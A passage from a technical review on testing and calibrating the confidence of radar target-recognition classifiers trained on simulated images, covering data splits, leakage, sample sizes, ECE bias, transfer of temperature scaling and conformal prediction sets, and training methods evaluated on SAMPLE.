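Some measured images may be used for training or calibration and the rest kept for the test. The images should be split by whatever will be new when the classifier is used. Putting all images of each vehicle on the same side of the split shows whether confidence remains reliable for a different T-72. Splitting by site or collection day shows whether it remains reliable on different ground or in different weather.

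Engineers should never split single images at random, because neighbouring views of a vehicle are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out. One official split of ATRNet-STAR nevertheless divides the images 70 to 30 at random. Shaya's network scored 91% on this split but only 23% on the official split by scene. The training sets also differed in size and content, so near-duplicates don't explain the whole difference.

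MSTAR's standard test has a similar weakness when measured images are in the training set. The training images were taken at 17 degrees elevation and the test images at 15, but Camus and colleagues note that the azimuths are almost all identical. So most test images have a close match in the training set, taken two degrees higher.

Some datasets don't allow the split a user needs. SAMPLE has no variants of any vehicle type, so holding out one vehicle means holding out its whole type.

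### Leaks that flatter the result

A split by vehicle doesn't help if all the vehicles stood on the same ground. To check for this, an engineer can blank out the vehicles and train a network on what is left. When Shaya did this on the random split of ATRNet-STAR, the network identified the missing vehicle 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A network given only the position of the blank square reached 5%, so position explains little of that result. In the split by scene, a background-only network was right 76% of the time on held-out images from the training scenes and 7% of the time on new scenes. A calibration set that shares its background with the test images can therefore make confidence look reliable when it will be unreliable at a new site.

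Measured images can also leak into training through an engineer's choices. An engineer who uses results on the test images to decide when to stop training, or how bright to make the simulated ground, is using those images for training, even if they are not in the training set.

Using the same labels twice has a similar effect. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a drop in accuracy on a new task predicts how well an old calibration works there, for language models that grade other models' answers. The correlation was 0.25 when they measured the two on separate labels and would have been 0.44 with shared labels. For the same reason, fitting a temperature on the test images makes calibration look better than it is.

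*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) suggests a way to check splits of road images for leaks, which would also suit measured radar images. The engineer deliberately leaks 10% and then 20% of the images, retraining the network each time. Detection scores rose by more than 12% at each step on a clean split, but never by more than 5% on a split that already had leaks, so a small gain suggests that the split already has leaks.

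The safest arrangement is for someone other than the developer to hold the test images. The MSTAR programme spent heavily on regular independent evaluations, according to *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999). *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (2002) describes data packages from which developers get images for development and self-testing, while the government keeps a separate part for its own assessment.

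### How many images a test needs

If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent images, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 images and 1.3 with 540. Doubling it gives a rough 95% margin, but the approximation is poor for small sets. With 45 of 50 images right, it gives 82% to 98%, while the Wilson interval, a more accurate formula for proportions, gives 79% to 96%. Ross (2001) found in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* that the widths of conventional intervals can be off by 10 to 15%.

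Views of the same vehicle are not independent. If the classifier gets one view of a truck wrong, it will probably get similar views wrong too. When each vehicle contributes $m$ images and the results for any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of images is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 540 images of ten vehicles and a correlation of 0.2 between images of the same vehicle, the effective sample size is 540/11.6, or about 46 independent images. This raises the standard error from 1.3 points to 4.4.

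More views of the same vehicles hardly help. As $m$ grows, the effective number approaches the number of vehicles divided by $\rho$, so images of ten vehicles can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent images. If the 540 images came from 54 vehicles with ten views each, they would be equivalent to 193 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the true value depends on the classifier and the vehicles. At 90% accuracy, a correlation of 0.2 means that accuracy varies between vehicles with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

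### Resampling by vehicle

An engineer can allow for the correlation without knowing its value by resampling whole vehicles. From a test set of ten vehicles, a computer draws ten at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the images of each vehicle it draws and recalculates the difference between average confidence and accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for that difference. If the images are paired, the two images in each pair stay together.

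Resampling whole photographs instead of patches can change a study's conclusion. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested a search-and-rescue robot's terrain classifier in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their intervals were about three times as wide when they resampled whole photographs.

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) adds a rule for calibrated classifiers. A calibration fitted on a separate set stays fixed during resampling, but one fitted on the test images by cross-validation needs to be refitted in every resample, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the fit.

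With only ten vehicles, the interval will usually be somewhat too narrow. The engineer should also list the accuracy and average confidence for each vehicle to show whether one or two vehicles cause most of the gap. If the vehicles stood at only two sites, even a carefully computed interval provides little information about a third site.

### Why ECE is never zero in a small sample

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero on average when it is tested on a limited number of images. Suppose such a classifier gives a confidence of about 0.9 to each of 50 images, sorted into five groups of ten. On average, nine answers in each group will be right, but by chance some groups will have eight and others ten. ECE counts both differences as errors instead of letting them cancel, so it averages about 0.07. With 540 independent images, it averages about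 0.02 with five groups and 0.04 with fifteen.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences typical of a network for photographs. Across a million samples of 200 images each, the usual estimate of expected calibration error (ECE), with 15 equally wide confidence groups, was systematically large. Groups with equal numbers of images gave less bias. The bias can also lead engineers to choose the wrong calibration method. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best of three methods for only three of ten networks, compared with seven for a version that uses as many groups as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence.

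*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes consistency sampling, which estimates how much ECE to expect from chance alone. The method replaces the real results with random ones drawn from the classifier's own probabilities, so an answer with a confidence of 0.9 counts as right with a probability of 0.9. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values for a calibrated classifier on these images. If the classifier's actual ECE is within that range, it is no evidence of miscalibration. The simple version treats images as independent, so if the test set has many views of few vehicles, the range should be higher than the one this version gives.

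*V-ECE* (2026) proposes learning the correction on one part of the data and measuring the calibration error on another. A poor fit then makes the estimate too low instead of too high, so a clearly positive estimate is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, studied a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They found that intervals from ordinary resampling miss its true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. They derive a corrected interval, but it assumes independent images. Resampling by vehicle is therefore less suited to ECE than to the Brier score, log loss, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

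### What a reviewer can accept

The engineer should set a tolerance before the test, such as a gap of 5 percentage points between average confidence and accuracy. The conclusions a reviewer can accept then depend on how many labelled measured images there are and how many vehicles they show.

| Labelled measured images | Acceptable claim about confidence |
|---|---|
| None | It is calibrated on simulated images (if tested) and untested on measured ones. |
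| A few dozen | It is clearly wrong on measured images, or the test found no large error. |
| Several hundred, from about ten vehicles | The same as for a few dozen. |
| Several hundred, from 40 or more vehicles | On average it is within the tolerance for this sensor and these kinds of vehicles and sites, if the whole interval is. |

Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration can't be guaranteed from unlabelled measured images alone. Suppose every measured image gets the same score, and the classifier is right on either 25% or 75% of them. A method that has only the images and scores must give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that any estimate of ECE made without labels can be off by at least 0.5 in the worst case. Assumptions such as covariate shift can rule out these cases, but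 any claim of calibration then depends on the assumption. A drop in average confidence on measured images is a good reason to collect labels, but the lack of a drop is not evidence that confidence is right.

A few dozen measured images can expose a large confidence error, but they are too few to confirm that a classifier's confidence is accurate. If results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.2, fifty images showing ten views each of five vehicles are worth about 18 independent ones. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is then about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the 35-point gap in the example. At 90% accuracy it is 7 points, so the test could easily miss 10 points of overconfidence.

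These labels may be more useful for fitting a new temperature, as long as the engineer doesn't test the result on the same images. In Afrin and Shihab's study of language models, a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new task made the Brier score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 13% for a temperature carried over from another task and 34% for Platt scaling carried over in the same way. By contrast, their formal test for failed calibration detected only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labels.

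Testing a classifier's confidence takes several hundred measured images. To show that average confidence is within 5 percentage points of accuracy, the standard error must be at most 2.5 points, even if the observed gap is zero. At 90% accuracy, this takes 144 independent images, or about 400 images from 40 vehicles if images of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.2. SAMPLE's 539 test pairs include only ten vehicles, so at that correlation they are not enough to establish that confidence is this close to accuracy.

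A good average also doesn't prove that the highest confidences are right. To be 95% sure that calls above a given confidence are right at least 95% of the time, a reviewer needs 59 independent such calls with no errors. To be 95% sure that they are right at least 99% of the time, the reviewer needs 299.

Small ECE values need similar caution. Wang estimates that, if the gap between confidence and accuracy changes only gradually with confidence, the smallest calibration error a test can detect is roughly the cube root of the ratio of the error rate to the number of images. At 90% accuracy, that is about 0.06 for 540 independent images and 0.13 for 46. When there are more images than an expert has time to label, using the classifier's confidence to choose which ones to label can make smaller calibration errors detectable. The engineer then has to weight each confidence level by its share of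 all the images, including the unlabeled ones.

Finding out which of two classifiers is better calibrated takes fewer labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared pairs of language models and found that fewer than 200 labels were enough on average in eight of nine settings.

If the interval for the calibration error includes zero, a developer can say that the test didn't distinguish the classifier from a calibrated one, as Sun and colleagues note. With few images, the interval will include zero for many badly calibrated classifiers too, so the reviewer should look at its upper end.

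## Applying a calibration fitted on simulated images to real ones

An engineer without measured images can still fit a calibration temperature on held-out simulated ones, but it may not suit measured images. No public study of military vehicles appears to report calibration error on measured images for a classifier calibrated only on simulated ones, either for SAMPLE or for infrared targets.

Two radar papers come close to testing this. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, calibrated target classifiers for tests with and without unknown vehicles. They used a small amount of measured data in both training and calibration, so their results apply to calibration with some measured images, not with simulated images alone. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*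 (2025) gives calibration errors for MSTAR, where every image is measured. Its results show that calibrating a radar classifier can be difficult even without simulated images. With a tenth of MSTAR's 3,671 images, one setting of the paper's method had an ECE of 0.30. Isotonic regression improved the network's raw confidence only slightly or made it worse.

The direct evidence comes from civilian colour images, and it is mixed.

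### A terrain classifier in a disaster arena

Argüello Ron and colleagues tested two models that a search-and-rescue robot uses to recognise what is in front of it. A robot simulator rendered 505 of their 1,240 images from a 3D model of a disaster-training arena, and the other 735 are photographs of the real arena. Because the simulation copies the arena in the photographs, it has an advantage similar to the one SAMPLE gets from 3D models fitted to the actual vehicles.

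The researchers used both models as already trained in an earlier robot project. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 104 simulated validation images, then applied each calibration unchanged to 52 other simulated images and 72 real ones.

The first model is a brain-inspired network that classifies patches of 64 by 64 pixels as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its possible answers compete until one wins, so nearly all the probability goes to a single class. This made the network badly overconfident even on simulated images. In its reliability diagrams, accuracy is below the diagonal throughout, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 0.99 on simulated patches and 0.98 on real ones, although the network classified only about 60% of each correctly.

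| Calibration fitted on simulated images | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, simulated | Accuracy, real | ECE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 0.385 | 0.581 | 0.403 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.604 | 0.055 | 0.581 | 0.067 |
| Platt scaling | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.650 | 0.073 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.689 | 0.044 | 0.667 | 0.071 |

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression each removed more than 80% of the calibration error on real images. The fitted temperature was 12, which flattens the probabilities drastically. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which can change the predicted class, also made the classifier more accurate. Most of that gain carried over to the real images.

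Temperature scaling had the highest ECE of the three methods on simulated images and the lowest on real ones. The intervals on real images overlap almost completely, so the study doesn't establish which method transfers best. Fitting a single number, as temperature scaling does, was still enough to get most of the benefit.

The raw calibration error was only 0.018 higher on real images than on simulated ones, which makes the result weaker evidence about simulation. Resampling single patches gives an interval of 0.005 to 0.032 for that increase, but resampling whole images, the sounder method, gives −0.022 to 0.059. That interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that going from simulated to real images hurt the classifier's calibration. The benefit of recalibrating is much more certain. Even if the interval for isotonic regression on real images were three times as wide as the one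 in the paper, it would run only from about 0.05 to 0.10, far below the raw error of 0.403.

The stable average also hides a change in one class. When the researchers treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question, the raw ECE for ground rose from 0.253 on simulated images to 0.324 on real ones, while wood's fell slightly. Similarly, a target classifier's calibration could suit most vehicles but leave the classifier overconfident about one type.

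The test was also easier than a robot's actual work. The researchers scored only patches in which one of the four terrain types covered at least 80% of the area, and choosing those patches requires the true labels. When they also included the patches without a terrain label, the raw ECE rose to 0.563 on simulated images and 0.567 on real ones. They report the effect of recalibration only for the selected patches. All the images show a single arena.

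### A segmenter that labelled 1% of the real pixels

The same calibrations harmed the other model, a version of YOLOv8 that outlines objects and surfaces and labels the pixels inside each outline. It leaves a pixel unlabelled if no outline with high enough confidence covers it.

| Calibration fitted on simulated images | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, simulated | Accuracy, real | ECE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
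| None | 0.540 | 0.448 | 0.985 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.540 | 0.201 | 0.985 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.566 | 0.301 | 0.985 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.570 | 0.301 | 0.985 | 0.248 |

The segmenter's scores in the top row are far better for real photographs than for simulated ones, but they cover very few pixels. Accuracy and ECE count only labelled pixels, and the segmenter labelled 6% of the pixels in the simulated test images and 1% in the real ones. More than half of its labels on real images were for a class that doesn't correspond to any terrain type, and the researchers left those out of the scoring too. The figures for real images therefore rest on about 217,500 pixels out of 66 million, or 0.3%. On those pixels, the segmenter's labels were nearly always correct and its confidence was nearly always close to 100%. Its ECE of 0.035 gives no information about the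 rest of the scene.

Temperature scaling then made the confidence on these pixels far too low to be useful. The segmenter was right only about half the time on simulated images, so the fit produced a temperature of 19 to reduce its confidence. On the real pixels, this temperature cut the average confidence to roughly 0.34, while 98.5% of the answers were still correct. Simulation usually causes the opposite error in target classifiers, overconfidence, which can lead an analyst to trust bad identifications. An analyst who relied on the values here would throw away good ones.

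The difference between simulated and real images does not fully explain this failure. None of the three calibrations worked properly on the simulated test images either, leaving an ECE of 0.20 to 0.30, even though the same simulator had produced the images they were fitted on. The validation set had over 650,000 labelled pixels, but these came from only 104 images, and pixels in the same image largely repeat each other. The share of pixels labelled as grass or wood also differed by a factor of more than two between the two simulated sets. An engineer can test a calibration on a second batch of simulated images without any measured ones, and if it fails there, it has little chance of working on a real sensor.

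Many target recognition systems can decline to name a vehicle. If a system declines more often on measured images than on simulated ones, its ECE may improve just because the remaining vehicles are easier to identify. A calibration result for such a system means little without the share of images in which it named a vehicle.

### Prediction sets fitted on simulated images

A classifier can express its uncertainty as a prediction set instead of a single confidence. The set is a list of classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. An analyst might get "T-72 or T-62" for a doubtful image and "T-72" for a clear one. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build these sets, also needs a calibration set.

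The version that Argüello Ron and colleagues used ranks the classes for each calibration image from most to least probable. It then records the sum of the probabilities up to and including that of the true class. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the true class is second, the total is 0.9. For a target of 90%, the method finds a threshold that about 90% of the recorded totals do not exceed. For a new image, it lists the classes in order as long as the running total stays within the threshold. The resulting sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average if the new images come from the same population as the calibration images.

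This method failed on the terrain classifier. Because the classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, the running total is practically 1 after the first class, whether that class is right or wrong. On simulated images, 87% of the recorded totals were within one ten-millionth of 1. The threshold was therefore 1, and every set contained all five of the network's outputs, the four terrain types and a background class. Such sets are uninformative because they contain the correct class no matter what the image shows. Giving more weight to the simulated images that most resembled real ones made no difference, since the totals were still close to 1. The researchers attribute the failure to the classifier's scores, not to the change from simulated to real images.

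Two other methods produced shorter sets. One divides the scores by a temperature first, again with a value of 12 chosen on simulated images. The other, adaptive conformal inference, starts from the simulated calibration but changes its target after every prediction. Each cell gives how often the sets contained the true class, followed by their average size:

| Target rate | With temperature, simulated | With temperature, real | Adaptive, real |
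|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes | 95.7%, 4.2 classes |
| 90% | 86.2%, 4.0 classes | 93.0%, 4.0 classes | 90.7%, 3.5 classes |
| 80% | 78.8%, 2.6 classes | 79.4%, 2.5 classes | 80.6%, 2.5 classes |

The adaptive method came closest to its target at every level, and the researchers recommend it, but it needs to learn the true class soon after each prediction. With a 90% target and the step size used here, the permitted miss rate falls by 0.9 percentage points when a set misses the true class and rises by 0.1 when a set contains it, so the changes balance when one set in ten misses. In this experiment, the feedback came from the correct labels of the real test images. In the field, someone would have to confirm each vehicle's type shortly after the classifier named it. A unit that could do that would have labelled measured images and would not need to rely on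 simulated ones.

The temperature method used no real labels, and at the 80% level it did about as well as the adaptive one. At 90% it was less predictable, with coverage below the target on simulated images and above it on real ones. None of the sets are small enough to be very helpful. A set of four of the five classes rules out only one, and a classifier that is right 58% of the time can't narrow the choice much further.

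*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proposes a method for transferring prediction sets from one sensor to another using paired images of the same scene, without labels from the new sensor. The method enlarges the sets where the transferred calibration doesn't fit the new images. It kept the intended coverage on photographs with artificial corruptions and on SEN12MS, a collection of satellite images from different sensors, but neither test involves simulated targets. SAMPLE has suitable pairs of simulated and measured images, but matching them requires knowing the vehicle type, so the measured images are in effect already labelled.

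### Simulated objects and real photographs

VisDA, a standard test for networks that learn from simulated images, has about 152,000 simulated images and 55,000 real photographs of 12 kinds of object. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *AUGCAL*, used it to compare temperature scaling with their own method, which addresses calibration during training. They trained a network on 80% of the simulated images and fitted the temperature on the other 20%. The network also saw the real photographs during training, without their labels, and reached an accuracy of about 92% on them, averaged over the classes.

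| Temperature | ECE on real photographs | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.895 |
| Fitted on simulated images | 0.082 | 0.940 |
| Fitted on altered simulated images | 0.085 | 0.920 |

The altered images in the bottom row have randomly disturbed fine detail, which makes them somewhat more like real photographs.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling increased both miscalibration and overconfidence. The increase in overconfidence is well supported, because confidence in wrong answers rose by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points with standard errors of about 0.4. The evidence for increased miscalibration is weaker, because the changes in ECE are no larger than about one standard error. ECE also had little room to rise, because when almost every confidence is close to 1, it roughly equals the share of wrong answers, here about 8%, and raising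 confidence further barely changes it. Temperature scaling made the wrong answers, which were already too confident, harder to spot without much change in ECE.

The paper doesn't list the fitted temperatures, but they must have been below 1, since confidence went up. The network was evidently more accurate than it was confident on the held-out simulated images, so the fit raised its confidence, as temperature scaling tends to do when accuracy on simulated images is very high. On the real photographs, its confidence needed to be lowered.

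A further experiment gives clearer evidence on ECE. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to a network trained with their own method, its ECE on real photographs rose from 0.072 to 0.080, with standard errors of about 0.001. Its confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.876 to 0.928. The researchers were promoting a rival to temperature scaling, but they compared the same network before and after scaling, so they had little room to bias the result through their choice of settings.

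Other networks trained for VisDA did benefit from a temperature. *PseudoCal* (2023) gives the ECE on real photographs for networks trained by three methods, each of which uses labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones:

| Training method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| BNM | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
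| MCC | 0.174 | 0.133 | 0.168 | 0.188 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the error by about a fifth for two networks and did nothing for the third. Vector scaling multiplies each class's score by one fitted number and adds another, so it fits 24 numbers for 12 classes. Matrix scaling turns each score into a mixture of all the scores and fits 156. It made all three networks worse than no calibration. The more numbers a method fits, the more it can adapt to patterns that exist only in the simulated images. This is a more likely explanation than a shortage of data, since tens of thousands of simulated images were available. An engineer who has only simulated images therefore has a reason to stay with temperature scaling, even though isotonic regression did no worse on the arena patches.

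*PseudoCal* also reports results on Office-31, which contains pictures of office objects from three sources, none of them simulated. For the ATDOC network, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.067 to 0.042 when the test images came from one source, but raised it from 0.122 to 0.224 when they came from another. Calibration can therefore fail as badly after a change of camera and setting as after a change from simulated to real images.

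*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) repeats the comparison on VisDA, Office-31 and two other datasets. Earlier methods that weight the source images to resemble the target images were only slightly better than a calibration fitted on the source images or no calibration, and were sometimes worse. The paper also reports that even after training had adapted the networks to the target images, their accuracy remained much lower on those images than on the source images, a difference that a calibration fitted on source images can't account for.

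### Why generated images give a rosier picture

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on artificial images were often about as well calibrated as networks trained on real photographs. This seems to contradict the results above, but the benchmark study measured raw confidence and fitted no calibration, so it does not show whether a correction carries over. Its artificial images also came from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, rather than from a simulator.

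Singh and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and on two harder variants. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as cartoons and sketches, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel. The networks trained on generated images were mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A they were poorly calibrated, and generally worse calibrated than networks trained on real photographs.

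The researchers suggest that this is because Stable Diffusion learned from hundreds of millions of pictures on the web. Cartoons, sketches and photographs like those in ImageNet are common there, but the odd cases in ImageNet-A are rare. The generated images therefore share much of the look of real photographs, including their lighting and backgrounds.

A physical simulator has no such source, so whatever the engineer leaves out is missing from every image. For example, the simulated half of SAMPLE models the ground as a uniform, randomly rough surface. Kim and colleagues point out that, as a result, its speckle (the grain of a radar image) and the reflectivity of its clutter differ noticeably from those of the measured images. But the engineer can set the vehicle's geometry and viewing angle exactly. An image generator may give a tank the wrong number of road wheels, or put bright points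 where radar echoes would not produce them. Generators have succeeded with photographs, but to do as well with radar images of foreign tanks they would need many measured examples to learn from, and those are scarce.

The favourable results also come mainly from networks that have little in common with a target classifier. SynCLR, one of the best of them, learned general visual features from 600 million generated images. The researchers then trained its last layer to classify images using over a million real, labelled photographs from ImageNet, as they did with its competitors. SynCLIP, which learned from 371 million generated images with captions, was not trained on those labels. Its ECE was 0.16, against 0.14 for the same kind of network trained on as many real images, but its accuracy was lower, at 55% against 66%.

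Target classifiers are closer to the networks trained directly on labelled generated images, which did worse than their counterparts trained on real photographs. The ECE of one such network depended heavily on how the images were made. It was 0.28 with 16 million images generated from class names alone and 0.16 with the same number generated from full captions. Adding images helped less than improving the descriptions, since one million captioned images already gave 0.25. If the same applies to radar, varying the ground, the vehicle's condition and the 3D model should improve confidence estimates more than simulating further half-degree steps of the same scene.

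The networks trained on generated images also lost more accuracy when the test images contained noise or blur. Across ten kinds of corruption, a standard network trained on real photographs kept 66% of its accuracy on average, while one trained on generated images kept 34%. The researchers attribute this to generated images lacking the noise and blur found in real collections. They measured accuracy, not confidence, but simulated sensor images can be too clean in the same way.

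### When a calibration carries over

The successes and failures follow from one condition. Take all images to which the classifier gives a raw confidence $s$. Let $a_{\mathrm{sim}}(s)$ be the share it gets right among the simulated ones, and $a_{\mathrm{real}}(s)$ the share among the measured ones. An ideal calibration fitted on simulated images replaces $s$ with $a_{\mathrm{sim}}(s)$. If it leaves the predicted classes alone, the calibration error on measured images is then at most

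$$\text{average of }\;\bigl|a_{\mathrm{sim}}(s) - a_{\mathrm{real}}(s)\bigr|$$

over the measured images. Before calibration, the error was the average of $|s - a_{\mathrm{real}}(s)|$. The calibration is sure to help if the first average is smaller than the second, which means that the classifier's confidence has to be wrong by a similar amount, and in the same direction, on both kinds of image.

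Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.95 and is right 75% of the time on simulated images and 70% on measured ones. Calibrating on the simulated images replaces 0.95 with 0.75, which reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy on measured images from 25 percentage points to 5. If the classifier is instead right on 98% of the simulated images and 60% of the measured ones, calibration replaces 0.95 with 0.98, and the gap on measured images grows from 35 points to 38.

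The terrain classifier's confidence was close to 1 on every patch because of how the network works, and its accuracy was near 60% on both simulated and real patches, so a correction learned from one set suited the other. The segmenter's confident answers were often wrong on simulated images but almost never wrong on the few real pixels it labelled. On VisDA, the network in the *AUGCAL* experiment was underconfident on simulated images and overconfident on real ones, and a temperature that corrected the underconfidence made the overconfidence worse.

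A calibration fitted on simulated images can remove errors caused by the network's design or training method, such as high confidence in every answer, but not errors caused by the simulator. The calibration images contain the same simulator errors as the training images.

Comparing overall accuracy on simulated and real images is only a rough check of whether a calibration will carry over. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75% but the scores on the difficult images fall with it, a given score may still correspond to the same chance of being correct, in which case the calibration still works. This may partly explain why Afrin and Shihab found such a weak link between a loss of accuracy and the failure of an old calibration in their language models. Accuracy can also stay the same while scores become too high for one class and too low for another.

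For target classifiers, the condition will often fail, because a network can classify nearly all held-out simulated images correctly at almost any score. The calibration then moves confidence towards 1 at almost every score, and the calibration error on measured images is close to the share of them that the network misclassifies. The best accuracies that Camus and colleagues reached were 86% on MSTAR and 66% on the modified SAMPLE. Confidence would then be about 14 and 34 percentage points too high, unless measured images received scores so low that hardly any simulated images shared them.

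## What can be done with simulated images alone

An engineer who has no measured images of a target can still train the classifier to make fewer mistakes on measured images, and can calibrate its confidence on simulated images that are harder than the training ones. Radar studies have tested these training methods well, but almost all of them report only accuracy. The evidence on calibration comes from civilian photographs and microscope images.

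### Training measures tested on SAMPLE

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on its measured ones. They raised accuracy from about 50% to over 95% by combining several training techniques.

The most effective measure was adding random noise to every pixel of the training images. Noise hides the smooth simulated ground and the fainter echoes, so the network has to rely on the strongest echoes and the general shape of the vehicle, which simulators are more likely to get right. The benefit varies widely between networks. Kim and colleagues added strong noise when training eight different networks, and accuracy on measured images rose by less than 1 percentage point for one and by 30 for another. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of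 one network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies reached 11% to 26% accuracy on measured images when trained without noise, and 73% to 92% when trained with the best noise level.

An engineer without measured images might not do as well, because Rainey and colleagues picked the noise level that worked best on measured images, as Inkawhich and colleagues had done. Simulated images wouldn't have helped them pick the best copy either. One copy was right on 98% of the simulated images but only 69% of the measured ones, while another was right on 93% and 87%.

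Rotating each training image by a random angle makes the network depend less on the vehicle's exact heading. The angles have to stay small because a radar shadow always points away from the radar, and a large rotation would turn the shadow in an impossible direction. Dropout keeps the network from relying on any single feature, such as an echo from a part that the 3D model puts in the wrong place.

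Inkawhich and colleagues also tried alternatives to the usual training loss, including label smoothing, mixup and adversarial training. Adversarial training alone added 13 percentage points on the original SAMPLE test.

A large network can easily memorise SAMPLE's 806 training images, but larger networks do not consistently perform worse. With the best training method that Kim and colleagues tested, a network with 0.3 million adjustable weights reached 91%, one with 11 million reached 95% and one with 134 million reached 88%.

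An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Camus and colleagues (2026) gained only half a percentage point by averaging five networks, probably because networks trained on the same simulated images make many of the same mistakes. An ensemble also makes the result vary less between training runs, which matters when repeating the same training can give anything from 73% to 92%.

### Measures that lower confidence

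Some of these measures lower confidence by design, label smoothing most directly, because it sets the target probability below 1. With ten vehicle types and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the true type is 0.91, so a network that fits its training images perfectly has a confidence of 0.91 on them. The engineer chooses this target before knowing how accurate the classifier will be. In the tests by Camus and colleagues, a constant confidence of 0.91 would have matched the accuracy of the label-smoothing recipe on the original SAMPLE images but exceeded it by 36 percentage points on the modified ones.

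Mixup teaches the network to give less than full confidence to blended images. If an image is 70% T-72 and 30% BMP-2, the network is trained to give the T-72 a confidence of 0.7. Confidence on unblended images often drops too, but mixup doesn't set it to any particular value.

An ensemble's confidence can never be higher than the average confidence of its members, because no member gives the ensemble's chosen type a higher probability than the type it ranks first. Suppose two networks give the T-72 probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, while a third gives 0.96 to the T-62 and 0.03 to the T-72. The ensemble chooses the T-72 with a confidence of 0.65, although its members' average confidence is 0.96. Averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree. If a simulation error causes the same mistake in all of them, the ensemble will be as confident as they are.

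Noise, rotation, dropout and adversarial training make the training task harder. This may also reduce confidence, but nobody sets the size of the reduction in advance.

Calibrating on clean simulated images afterwards can undo the reduction in confidence from label smoothing. Suppose the network trained with label smoothing classifies 99% of held-out simulated images correctly, with a confidence of 0.91. It is underconfident on those images, so temperature scaling will raise its confidence. If the nine wrong types have equal scores, the fitted temperature is about 0.66, which raises confidence to 0.99.

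Inkawhich and colleagues reported accuracy and how well their networks rejected unknown vehicles, so their results don't show whether confidence became calibrated. *SAR Image Authentic Assessment with Bayesian Deep Learning and Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhuang and Huang, 2023) compared the calibration of an ordinary network on radar targets with that of a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. In preliminary tests with a limited range of viewing angles, the Bayesian network was more accurate and better calibrated. But missing angles are a different problem from simulation errors, and a simulator can easily supply images from those angles.

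### Varying the simulation

Newer studies vary specific parts of the simulated scene. Kim and colleagues' soft segmented randomization changes the ground while largely preserving the vehicle's strongest echoes. It fits three bell curves to each simulated image's distribution of pixel brightness. The two darker curves mostly represent ground and shadow, and the brightest represents the vehicle. The method adds noise to the image, then randomly changes the averages of the two darker curves by up to 60% and their widths by up to 40%. It then adjusts the pixel values to match the new distribution. Because the method never assigns a pixel firmly to ground or vehicle, it also changes the vehicle's weaker echoes.

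The table gives accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images for four of the eight networks, in percent:

| Network | Simulated images unchanged | Strong noise only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 79 | 80 | 94 |
| AConvNet | 56 | 86 | 91 |
| ResNet18 | 52 | 62 | 95 |
| VGG-16 | 40 | 66 | 88 |

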